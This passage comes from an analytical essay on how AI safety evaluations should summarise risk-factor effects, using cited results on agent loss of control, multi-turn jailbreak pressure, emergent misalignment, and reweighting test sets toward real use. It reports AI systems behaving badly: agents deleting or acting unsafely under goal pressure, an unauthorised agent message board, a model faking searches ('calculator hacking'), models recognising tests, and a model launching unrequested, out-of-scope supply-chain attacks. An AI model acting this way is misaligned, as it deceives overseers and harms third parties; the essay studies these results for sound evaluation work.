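Goal pressure has an average effect of 3.2 points, which is the mean of its effects in four conditions. In the two conditions where no unsafe action is available, the effect is zero by construction. When an unsafe action is available and the constraints are intact, the published totals imply that pressure raises failures from 13 in 150 runs to 15 in 150, or 1.3 points. When an unsafe action is available and the constraints are missing, pressure raises the failure rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, or 11.4 points.

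The next table shows the averages for other mixes of conditions, assuming that the constraints are absent independently of whether an unsafe action is available.

| Constraints missing | Unsafe action available | Effect of availability | Effect of missing constraints | Effect of goal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of runs | 50% of runs | 32.2 | 22.8 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 100% | 11.6 | 45.7 | 1.8 |
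| 95% | 5% | 52.7 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 100% | 52.7 | 45.7 | 10.8 |

Even the ranking of the factors can differ between the experiment and a deployment. Availability has a larger average effect than missing constraints in the experiment, but missing constraints matter about four times as much as availability for an email assistant that always has permission to delete messages and loses its constraints in 5% of runs. Ying and colleagues regard the pattern across combinations as more informative than any average, and they warn that their pooled rates for each model "are not deployment rates".

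The pattern also suggests that developers could keep the summaries as long as they preserve the constraints in them. In a follow-up across ten new domains, agents under pressure with an unsafe action available lost control in 62% of runs when the constraints were missing and in 0% when the constraints were restored. In four of those domains, the researchers also tested a summary that kept the constraints, and again no agent lost control.

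Dividing the results further by model is less informative. The effect of goal pressure in the dangerous combination varies from −6.7 to +26.6 points.

| Model | Without pressure | With pressure | Effect (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 36.7% | 63.3% | +26.6 | 2 to 51 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 50.0% | 66.7% | +16.7 | −8 to 41 |
| hy4-preview | 40.0% | 50.0% | +10.0 | −15 to 35 |
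| glm-5.3-flash | 33.3% | 43.3% | +10.0 | −14 to 34 |
| minimax-m2.7 | 86.7% | 80.0% | −6.7 | −25 to 12 |

Each rate comes from only 30 runs. The intervals, which treat the runs as independent, overlap heavily, and a standard test for differences between the five effects gives a p-value of about 0.28. The models may well differ, but these data are also compatible with one common effect of about 10 points, so they don't show that goal pressure is harmless for minimax-m2.7.

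### Different effects from similar baselines

So far, much of the variation between prompts has come from where they sit on the logistic curve. Effects can also vary for reasons that a baseline doesn't reveal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment by training one copy of GPT-4o on insecure code and another on secure code. They asked both copies the same eight questions, none about code, and scored the answers for alignment, with 100% as the best score.

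| Question | Secure code | Insecure code | Fall in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is your wish? | 98.0% | 65.9% | 32.1 |
| Ruler of the world | 96.7% | 66.8% | 29.9 |
| Three thoughts | 87.9% | 74.7% | 13.2 |
| Gender roles | 98.3% | 87.9% | 10.4 |
| Quick buck | 92.5% | 83.7% | 8.9 |
| Dinner party | 94.0% | 90.1% | 3.9 |
| I feel bored | 97.4% | 94.9% | 2.6 |
| Enough of my husband | 93.5% | 91.4% | 2.1 |

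The mean fall is 12.9 points, but the median is 9.7. The two questions about wishes and power account for 60% of the total fall. Schreiber and Goldstein's summary figure for the eight questions is 11.7 points, possibly because it weights the answers differently.

"What is your wish?" and "I feel bored" have almost the same score after training on secure code, but one score falls twelve times as much as the other. A model with only the baseline and one common shift would predict nearly equal falls, in both log-odds and percentage points. These are alignment scores, not harm rates, but a risk factor could likewise affect some subjects more than others. An odds ratio would then hide that variation, as an average does.

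### Factors with many levels

Some risk factors, such as the length of a conversation, have many levels, so the effect of one more unit depends on the starting point. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured this for three open-weight models. They used two harmful requests, one about specialised medical advice and one about weapons, and had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pressing for an answer. A safety classifier labelled every response as safe or unsafe.

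For short conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two alternative messages at every turn and followed all the branches up to the assistant's sixth response. For long conversations, they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request up to the assistant's 51st response. They count messages from both sides, so these are depths 11 and 101 in their paper. The table converts their rates of safe responses into rates of unsafe ones.

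| Model and request | 1st response | 6th response | 51st response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 10% | 54% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 0% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 0% | 57% | 78% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 0% | 39% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 15% | 62% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 0% | 48% | 64% |

The unsafe rate, averaged over the six rows, rises from 4% to 51% over the first five additional responses, or about 9 points per response. It then rises to 70% over the next 45, or about 0.4 points per response. A single figure for the whole range would be 1.3 points per response, which is about a seventh of the actual rate over the first five responses and three times the actual rate over the next 45.

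The odds ratio per response isn't constant either, because the log-odds of the average rate rise by about 0.63 per response at first and by about 0.02 later. An evaluator who extended the early trend in a logistic model would predict that practically every response is unsafe well before the 51st.

Three models, two requests and one classifier are a narrow basis for general claims about long conversations. Every extra turn also added another message from a hostile user, so conversation length and the amount of hostility increased together. The curves describe persistent pressure, and the curve for a long friendly conversation could be very different.

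A curve can also change direction. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. Unsafe medical guidance appeared in 26.4% of first responses, 63.0% of second responses and 53.1% of third responses. The average change is +13 points per turn, but the rate rose by 37 points and then fell by 10. It also depended on the content of the follow-up. When the first response was safe, the second was unsafe in 79.9% of conversations where the follow-up compared the user with other people, and in 21.5% where it asked about obtaining medicines. *SafeMT* (2025), by contrast, found a roughly steady increase in harmful responses from multimodal models as dialogues grew from two turns to eight.

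Different models can have curves that slope in opposite directions. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant or distracting text to harmful agent tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to either 10% or 40% (the abstract and the results section differ). If the 40% figure is used for Grok, the two changes almost cancel, and an average across the models would show little effect of length. Grok 4 Fast also lost the ability to complete the tasks, including harmless ones, so its lower refusal rate doesn't by itself show more harm. Evaluators therefore need a curve for completed harm alongside the one for refusals.

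Some factors, such as a model's reasoning-effort setting, have levels that are ordered but not equally spaced, so "one more unit" has no fixed meaning. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) describes results that OpenAI published after its agents set up an unauthorised message board during an evaluation. Almost no agents used the board at the three lowest of seven reasoning-effort settings, while about 7% did at the highest. An average change per setting would suggest some risk at every step, whereas the seven rates show where participation begins.

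Evaluators can use a curve in a second way, to show how the effect of an on/off factor changes with another variable. Liu, Liu and Xu (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects*, define it as:

θ(x) = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] among cases with X = x

Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes with and without the factor, and X is the second variable, which Liu and colleagues call the moderator. If X were conversation length, θ(10) would be the average effect of goal conflict at turn 10. Analysts usually plot θ against x with an uncertainty band. They often assume that θ is a straight line, but this can be wrong, so Liu and colleagues describe more flexible methods. Each point on the curve is still an average over everything except X.

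### Headlines, noise and selective reporting

Readers and policymakers often need a headline figure. A company that delays a release when a risk factor adds more than 5 percentage points of harm needs one number to compare with that threshold. A policy can specify the condition that matters, such as "with constraints missing and deletion allowed", but someone planning for total harm still needs an average.

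A table of rates can serve both purposes. Any reader who knows how common each combination is can calculate an average from the table, as in the recalculation of Tencent's results above. The average alone is not enough to reconstruct the table, so a report can lead with an average as long as it also gives the rates and weights used to calculate it.

This becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Three on/off factors have eight combinations, but 12 have 4,096. The *Propensity Inference* study collected about 27,000 runs per AI model, which would leave fewer than seven runs per combination even if every factor had only two settings. An evaluator then has to merge combinations or assume a statistical model, and both reintroduce some kind of averaging.

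Averages can also be divided into smaller groups with no natural stopping point. Tencent's 62% for the dangerous combination is an average over ten new domains, with rates from 20% for granting access rights to 100% for rolling back software. Each domain had 25 runs, so the 95% interval around the 20% is 9% to 39%. Dividing each domain by model would leave five runs per rate. Partial pooling can make these estimates more stable, but only by pulling them towards an overall average.

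Subgroups also give evaluators more results to choose from. If an evaluator tests a factor that has no effect in 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will look significant. The eight questions in the emergent misalignment study show how much selection can matter. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the researchers who discovered the effect picked those questions after seeing the answers, because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on the eight questions but only 6% on 48 preregistered ones. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the average fall in score was 11.7 points on the eight questions and 6.5 on the 48.

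As with reference inputs, the usual protection is to fix the subgroups beforehand and report all of them. Liu and colleagues assume that researchers commit to their moderator before collecting data. Ying and colleagues set a rule in advance for the ten new domains. A domain counted as vulnerable if agents lost control in at least 40% of runs and at least three of the five models did so. Eight domains qualified. The rule kept the researchers from moving the threshold to suit the results, but the estimates were still noisy. Customer refunds qualified at 48%, with an interval from 30% to 67%, which extends below the threshold.

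An evaluator who doesn't know which subgroups matter can look for them in half of the prompts and estimate the effect in each subgroup from the other half, though the estimates will be less precise.

Quantiles describe the spread without requiring subgroups. The evaluator computes the effect on each prompt and reports, for example, the median and the 95th percentile. In the 90/10 example these are 1.6 and 46.2 points, and a reader learns far more from them than from the average of 6.0. Eight questions are too few for a 95th percentile, but a report could give the median fall of 9.7 points and the range from 2.1 to 32.1.

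The evaluator has to take quantiles of the per-prompt effects, not compare quantiles of the harm rates. Suppose a factor raises the harm rate from 10% to 30% on half the prompts and lowers it from 30% to 10% on the other half. The distribution of harm rates is the same with and without the factor, so every quantile is unchanged, although the factor changes the harm rate by 20 percentage points on every prompt.

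Noise exaggerates the outer quantiles. If a factor raised the harm rate from 30% to 40% on every prompt and the evaluator ran each prompt 20 times per condition, the standard error for each prompt would be about 15 points. The 95th percentile of the estimated effects would be about 35 points, even though no prompt has an effect above 10 points. More runs per prompt, or a hierarchical model that estimates the true spread separately from the noise, would reduce this error. Studying the most extreme prompts requires other methods, because a test set may not contain any.

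## Which prompts the summary should stand for

To interpret either the average effect or the effect at a stated input, readers need to know how often each kind of prompt occurs. The average weights each kind of prompt by its frequency, so a different mix of prompts gives a different average effect. The effect at a stated input doesn't change with the mix, but it is a poor guide to the total if the input is rare.

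The table recomputes the 90/10 example for three mixes of ordinary and borderline prompts, with no change in the assistant.

| Share of borderline prompts | Average effect (points) | Effect at the average input (points) | Pooled odds ratio | Extra harmful responses per million | Share of the extra harm from borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 20,000 | 23% |
| 10% | 6.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 60,000 | 77% |
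| 50% | 23.9 | 15.3 | 3.8 | 239,000 | 97% |

The average effect in the last row is twelve times that in the first. If a developer's test set moved from one mix of prompts to the other between two model releases, a reader could easily mistake the difference in average effect for a change in the model. The effect on a borderline prompt stays at 46.2 points, but borderline prompts account for less than a quarter of the extra harm in the first row and almost all of it in the last.

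Past frequencies are a poor guide to which prompts people will send when they are trying to cause harm. An attacker who knows which prompts are borderline will send only those, so the average effect in that attacker's conversations is 46.2 points, regardless of what other users send.

### Three populations

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they turn a logistic regression into a predicted risk. Muller and MacLehose (2014), in *Estimating predicted probabilities from logistic regression*, review three methods and argue that each corresponds to a different target population. *Marginal standardization* averages the predictions with weights that reflect the target population, which corresponds to the average effect. *Prediction at the modes* sets each background variable to its most common value. *Prediction at the means* corresponds to the effect at the average input. They recommend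 marginal standardization for conclusions about a whole population and advise against prediction at the means when a background variable has only two values (in an AI evaluation, whether a prompt is borderline is one such variable).

An evaluator who averages over prompts still has to say which population the average describes. It could be the test set, the wider class of prompts that resemble it, or the prompts people send in real use.

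The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. The report distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The same distinction applies to a harm rate or to the effect of a risk factor.

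The two estimates are often close, but generalized accuracy needs a wider interval. The standard error in the 90/10 example likewise rose from 0.5 to 1.4 points when the 100 prompts were treated as a sample from a larger population. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

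Keller and colleagues compare simple averages with mixed models, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions. They also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, the language models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, but answered each question more consistently in one set.

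This division strongly affects how much a risk factor changes the harm rate. Suppose two test sets both have a baseline harm rate of 10%. In the first, a tenth of the prompts almost always lead to harm and the rest almost never do. In the second, every prompt leads to harm in 10% of runs. Adding 2 to each prompt's log-odds of harm barely changes the harm rate on the first test set but raises it by 35 percentage points on the second. Evaluators can tell the two test sets apart by running each prompt repeatedly, but not from the overall baseline.

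The usual assumption that the random effects follow a bell curve can be wrong, though. In the 90/10 example, the log-odds form two clusters. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would give a mean baseline of 1.2% instead of 2.9%, and an average effect of 5.4 points instead of 6.0. Fitting a model to the results might produce a different curve, so evaluators should check that the model's predictions match the observed rates.

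Generalized accuracy is accuracy on questions similar to those in the benchmark, not accuracy in deployment. If an evaluator wrote 100 emails to provoke a conflict, the result generalizes to other emails written to provoke one. Adding more such emails would narrow the interval around the estimate, but the estimate may still have little to do with ordinary email.

In software engineering, a program's *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in actual use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, use such profiles as weights to combine results from different subjects. A law firm and a software company could therefore get different reliability figures from the same test results. They argue that benchmarks cannot establish reliability when the users'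 profile differs from the mix of questions in the benchmark. Their method treats each task as a fresh session, so it doesn't cover agents whose earlier actions affect later ones.

### Test sets designed to find failures

Evaluators have good reasons to build unrepresentative test sets. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 ordinary requests, a random sample of 1,000 will most likely contain no failures, so the evaluator will learn nothing about what causes them. Evaluators therefore write scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, and revise them until some misbehaviour appears. *Propensity Inference* developed its scenarios this way.

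This kind of revision inflates the percentage-point effect as well as the baseline. Scenarios in which the model never or always misbehaves are of little use, so revision tends to move prompts towards the steep part of the logistic curve, while most ordinary requests lie on the flat part. An odds ratio might also hold in ordinary use, but a test set without ordinary requests can't show that it does.

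Other test sets consist of prompts on which an earlier model failed. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two new ones, on mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal responses, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic" (real use by customers).

Such a set can also bias a comparison against the older model. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 2% of all prompts, and their failures are independent. On a set made up of the old model's failures, the old model would fail every time and the new one about 2% of the time, although neither is safer overall. Including failures from every generation of models being compared reduces this bias.

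The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work. It labelled 99% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5% of real conversations. In alignment tests, 62% to 76% of its reasoning traces contained some thinking about oversight, compared with 0.12% in real use.

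A test set built to find failures can show that a behaviour is possible and which conditions make it more or less likely within that set, but not how often it occurs among ordinary users. Even the ranking of two risk factors may be different for ordinary users, since one factor may matter mainly on prompts that the evaluator had to work hard to construct.

### Evidence from ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives figures for an October 2025 update to GPT-5, both in real use and on hard test cases. The hard-case figures come from automated scoring of more than 1,000 difficult conversations per topic. The table adds a column with the fall in non-compliant responses on those conversations, which makes the results easier to compare with OpenAI's estimates for real traffic.

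| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Compliant responses on hard cases, before and after the update | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Fall in non-compliant responses on hard cases | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in non-compliant responses in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

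A health authority can use the first two rows to see roughly how many people have such conversations. The developer can use the scores on hard cases to check whether the update fixed the kinds of response that earlier models got wrong. The last row estimates how much the update helped users, and for two of the three subjects the improvement is smaller than on the hard cases. Part of that gap could come from how OpenAI selected the cases or from differences in grading.

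None of these figures measures the rate of harm in real use. OpenAI published the percentage by which non-compliant responses fell, but not the level they fell from or to, so a reader can't calculate how many people still received one. OpenAI also cautions that conversations this rare are hard to detect and that its estimates may change significantly.

An evaluator also has to choose the unit of the population, such as users or messages. In these figures, the share of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a week is seven times the share of messages that do. An average over messages gives heavy users more weight than an average over users does, and neither is right for every purpose.

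Williams and colleagues at OpenAI later published harm rates in real use. They also tested *deployment simulation*, their method for predicting those rates before a model's release. They take a random sample of recent conversations, remove the old model's last response, and have the new model write a replacement. Another language model then checks the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

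The next table compares the rates in real use with the failure rates on what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, real prompts that had previously led to misbehaviour. Each cell gives the figure for GPT-5.2, then the figure for its successor, GPT-5.4.

| Kind of harmful output | In real use, per 100,000 responses | On Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7, 110.2 | 3.9%, 6.7% |
| Harassment | 56.0, 63.4 | 19.0%, 21.0% |
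| Hate | 17.8, 39.0 | 2.1%, 5.7% |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9, 15.9 | 2.1%, 2.9% |
| Graphic violence | 11.4, 13.7 | 9.1%, 16.9% |
| Extremism | 0.8, 4.6 | 0%, 0% |

No single factor converts the failure rate on hard prompts into the rate in real use. For GPT-5.4, the rate on hard prompts is about 60 times the rate in real use for sexual content and about 1,200 times for graphic violence. Graphic violence looks like the more serious weakness on the hard prompts, but disallowed sexual content is eight times as common in real use.

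The rates in the columns can also move in opposite directions. Help with violent wrongdoing became more common on the hard prompts and less common among users. Extremist output never appeared on the hard prompts, but its rate among users rose almost sixfold. The earlier rate is based on only about two cases.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that deployment simulation predicted rates in real use with a median error of a factor of 1.5. It also predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between successive models, compared with 7 of 13 for the hard prompts.

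The method has also had failures. It predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's.

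Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and the real software, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is fairly encouraging for using last month's traffic as weights for next month's, at least for chat. The estimate doesn't cover a new product that attracts a different kind of request.

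These are harm rates for whole models, not effects of a risk factor. But a developer could use the same conversations to estimate the factor's average effect by having the model write each response twice, once with the factor and once without it.

### Results with safeguards switched off

Evaluators also choose the settings of the system around the model. UK AISI tests some models after disabling their *cyber classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block misuse for hacking. OpenAI explains that UK AISI did this in one exercise to measure the model's underlying capability. The resulting effects or harm rates are for a stated setting, and they describe a system that most customers can't use.

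The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, are of this kind. That month, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* on simulations that UK AISI ran with the classifiers switched off. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. A pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, though nobody had requested it and the targets were out of bounds. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

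OpenAI's tests rank the two models the other way round. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post from the security company Socket, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI also states that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The two sets of results are compatible because they come from different tasks and count different behaviour. But a reader who saw only one set would draw the wrong conclusion about the other, so the claim "Astra oversteps more often than Sol" is incomplete without the tasks and settings.

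Converting the 29.2% to a rate in ordinary use requires knowing how often the classifiers stop such an attack and how often users give the model such a task. To take two invented numbers, if the classifiers stopped 95% of the attacks and one session in 10,000 involved such a task, there would be about 1.5 attacks per million sessions. A much higher rate would be just as consistent with the test.

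The 29.2% figure is more directly relevant for deciding whether to give trusted customers a version without classifiers, or for judging how much depends on the classifiers working. An average over ordinary users would be the wrong figure for either purpose. To measure how much protection the classifiers provide, the evaluator can treat their absence as a risk factor and run the same tasks with and without them.

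When such a test pools several models, the result again depends on how much weight each model gets. In an earlier exercise, UK AISI counted 10 runs out of 122, or 8%, in which agents with live internet access took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. But 17 of the 19 actions in those runs came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the 8% depends heavily on how many of the 122 runs used that model.

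### Reweighting a test set

An evaluator who knows the mix of prompts in real use can often correct for an unrepresentative test set. Epidemiologists routinely make this kind of correction, which they call standardisation. *Standardisation of rates using logistic regression*, for example, fits a model of a thyroid disorder to a study sample, predicts the risk for each combination of age and sex, and weights each prediction by the number of people with that combination in the national population.

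For a risk factor in an AI evaluation, the steps are:

1. Divide the prompts into types within which the effect is fairly uniform.
2. Estimate the percentage-point effect for each type from the test set.
3. Classify a random sample of real requests to estimate what share of use each type makes up.
4. Multiply each type's effect by its share and add up the results.

If 1% of real requests are borderline, the average effect in the 90/10 example is 0.99 × 1.55 + 0.01 × 46.2 = 2.0 points. The evaluator can get the same answer by weighting each prompt by its type's share in real use divided by that type's share in the test set, so that each borderline prompt counts for 0.1 and each ordinary one for 1.1. To report a pooled odds ratio, the evaluator has to reweight the two harm rates before computing the odds. Both types have an odds ratio of 7.4, so averaging their odds ratios would give 7.4 for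 every mix.

If the results are reweighted, a test can reasonably include a much higher share of borderline prompts than real use does. A representative set of 100 prompts would contain about one borderline prompt, which is too few to estimate the effect on that type well.

The data for the third step are hard to get. Usually only the developer has the logs, and a company about to launch a product has none. If 10 of 1,000 sampled requests were borderline, the estimated borderline share would range from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the estimated average effect from 1.8 to 2.4 points.

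Misclassification can cause larger errors. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of borderline requests but also flags 2% of ordinary ones. If 1% of requests are actually borderline, it would flag 2.9% of all requests, most of them wrongly, and the estimated average effect would be 2.8 points instead of 2.0. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The evaluator could correct the estimated share by checking a sample of flagged and unflagged requests by hand.

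The method also assumes that prompts of a given type are alike in the test set and in real use. Weighting by subject alone doesn't ensure this if the evaluator chose difficult prompts within the subject. After the October 2025 update, 8% of GPT-5's responses to the hard mental health cases were still non-compliant, and 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania. Multiplying the two gives 8 bad responses per million messages, but this can't be used as an estimate for real use because the 8% comes from conversations that OpenAI chose for being likely to go wrong.

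Reweighting can't account for a type of prompt that the test set lacks, because there is no result to weight. Suppose 10% of real requests belong to an untested type, and the other 90% contribute 1.4 points to the average effect. The effect on the untested type could lie anywhere between −100 and +100 points, so the average effect in real use could be anything from −8.6 to +11.4 points. If the untested type made up only 1% of requests, the range would be 0.5 to 2.5 points. A fitted logistic model can predict the effect on the untested type, but the prediction rests on the model's assumptions, not on observations of that type.

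In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outside researchers could run deployment simulations with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, instead of OpenAI's private logs. It worked moderately well for ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues put the average error across three models at a factor of 2.4 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

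The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have completed a task. WildChat contains few conversations in which these could arise. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Giving more weight to the longest conversations wouldn't help much, because users in 2023 weren't asking models to do long tasks with tools.

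OpenAI's private sample leaves out business customers, API requests, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, so even these production rates describe only part of real use. An evaluator who finds such a gap can write prompts to fill it, or report the average for the prompt types tested along with the share of use they cover.

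## Rare failures, repeated attempts and severity

The average effect of a risk factor predicts how many extra harmful responses the factor will cause, but this count can be a poor measure of harm. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can keep asking until the model gives them, and after the first harmful response a second one adds little. One catastrophic response can also do more damage than thousands of mild ones. In both cases, harm is not proportional to the probability that a single response is harmful, and the prompts that contribute most to the average effect may not be the ones where the factor adds the most harm.

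### A hundred attempts at the same prompt

If a prompt has a harm rate of p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one harmful response in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table gives these probabilities for the 90/10 example, without and with goal conflict.

| Attempts | Ordinary prompt | Effect (points) | Borderline prompt | Effect (points) | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
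| 1 | 0.25%, 1.8% | +1.6 | 26.9%, 73.1% | +46.2 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 2.4%, 16.6% | +14.2 | 95.6%, 100% | +4.4 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 21.9%, 83.7% | +61.8 | 100%, 100% | 0 | 55.6 |
| 1,000 | 91.6%, 100% | +8.4 | 100%, 100% | 0 | 7.6 |

With one attempt, the ten borderline prompts account for 77% of the average effect. With 100 attempts, the ordinary prompts, which seemed safe, account for all of it, because a user would get a harmful response to the borderline prompts even without goal conflict. At 1,000 attempts the effect is small again, because the user nearly always succeeds even without goal conflict. A report that gives an effect at a stated input should therefore also state the number of attempts.

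The odds ratio for an ordinary prompt also changes, from 7.4 for one attempt to 18 for 100 attempts. But the single-attempt odds ratio is more useful than the single-attempt effect of 1.6 percentage points. When failures are rare, it is close to the ratio of the harm rates, which determines how much sooner a persistent user gets a harmful response. To have a 50% chance of getting one from an ordinary prompt, a user needs about 280 attempts without goal conflict and about 38 with it.

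The same reasoning applies to a million users who each ask once. If every prompt has a harm rate of one in a million, a factor with an odds ratio of 7.4 raises that rate by only 0.0006 percentage points, but it raises the chance of at least one harmful response among the million from 63% to 99.9%. For a failure that must never happen, an odds ratio reported with the baseline rate is easier to interpret than such a small difference.

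For other kinds of harm, each harmful response adds to the total. A spammer can use every message the model writes, so the single-attempt effect ranks the prompts correctly however many times the spammer tries. An evaluator has to decide which kind of harm they are measuring before choosing a summary.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much repetition matters for real models. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. For each request, they took each model's most predictable response, then sampled 10,000 random responses.

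| Model | Requests with a harmful response, single response | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column but not in the second. The judge's mistakes also add up over so many samples. A judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even if every response were harmless. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge seldom makes such mistakes on that model's refusals, but it could be less accurate on another model's.

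### When attempts are not independent

The formula treats each attempt as an independent draw from the same distribution. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks for AI agents, states this condition for its own repeated-attempt figures, with the task and setup held fixed. Deployed systems often violate it. If the software stores its first answer and returns it again, 100 attempts are equivalent to one. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists less obvious links between responses, such as shared users, shared retrieved documents and earlier turns in a conversation, and argues that evaluators must justify independence instead of assuming it.

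*UpSkill* (2026), a paper on making language models' answers more varied, gives a rule of thumb for the effective number of attempts:

effective attempts ≈ k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two attempts. The table applies the rule to 100 attempts at an ordinary prompt.

| Correlation between attempts | Effective attempts | Without goal conflict | With goal conflict | Effect (points) |
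|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 21.9% | 83.7% | 61.8 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 11.7% | 59.8% | 48.1 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 2.2% | 15.3% | 13.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25% | 1.8% | 1.6 |

*UpSkill* calls the rule crude, and the third row shows why. If the correlation of 0.1 arises because the prompt's harm rate varies between sessions according to a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1), the exact effect is about 28 points, more than twice what the rule gives. An evaluator who needs the figure for 100 attempts should make 100 attempts under the conditions a real user would face.

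Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk. A user who learns from each refusal may raise the harm rate with every attempt, and rewording alone can raise it sharply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, Phi-4's estimated harm rate was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. Conversely, a provider may block an account after a few suspicious requests, so the user never reaches 100 attempts.

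Trying another AI model may not be an independent attempt either. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding models chains of 20 requests and recorded where each model first failed. When two models both failed on a chain, their first failures fell on the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with the 5.4% expected if the positions were independent. These were programming errors, so the overlap for harmful responses could be larger or smaller.

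### Why the average curve can have a shape no prompt has

Even when attempts at each prompt are independent, a model's average rate does not determine its results over repeated attempts, because prompts differ. On the auditing tasks in *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each pass 29% of single runs. If every task had a 29% pass rate, each model would pass all eight runs of a task about 0.005% of the time. GLM-5.2 actually passes all eight on 16% of tasks, and Kimi K3 on none. GLM-5.2 passes some tasks reliably, while Kimi K3's successes are more scattered. These tasks measure auditing success rather than safety, but the same arithmetic would apply to two models with equal harm rates.

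Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain a puzzle that these differences create. In earlier studies, language models attempted mathematics problems many times, or researchers tried many times to get harmful responses from them. In both, the average success rate approached 100% along a *power law*, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining gap by the same factor. On any single problem, however, the gap should close exponentially, which is far faster.

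Their derivation, put in terms of harmful responses, runs roughly as follows:

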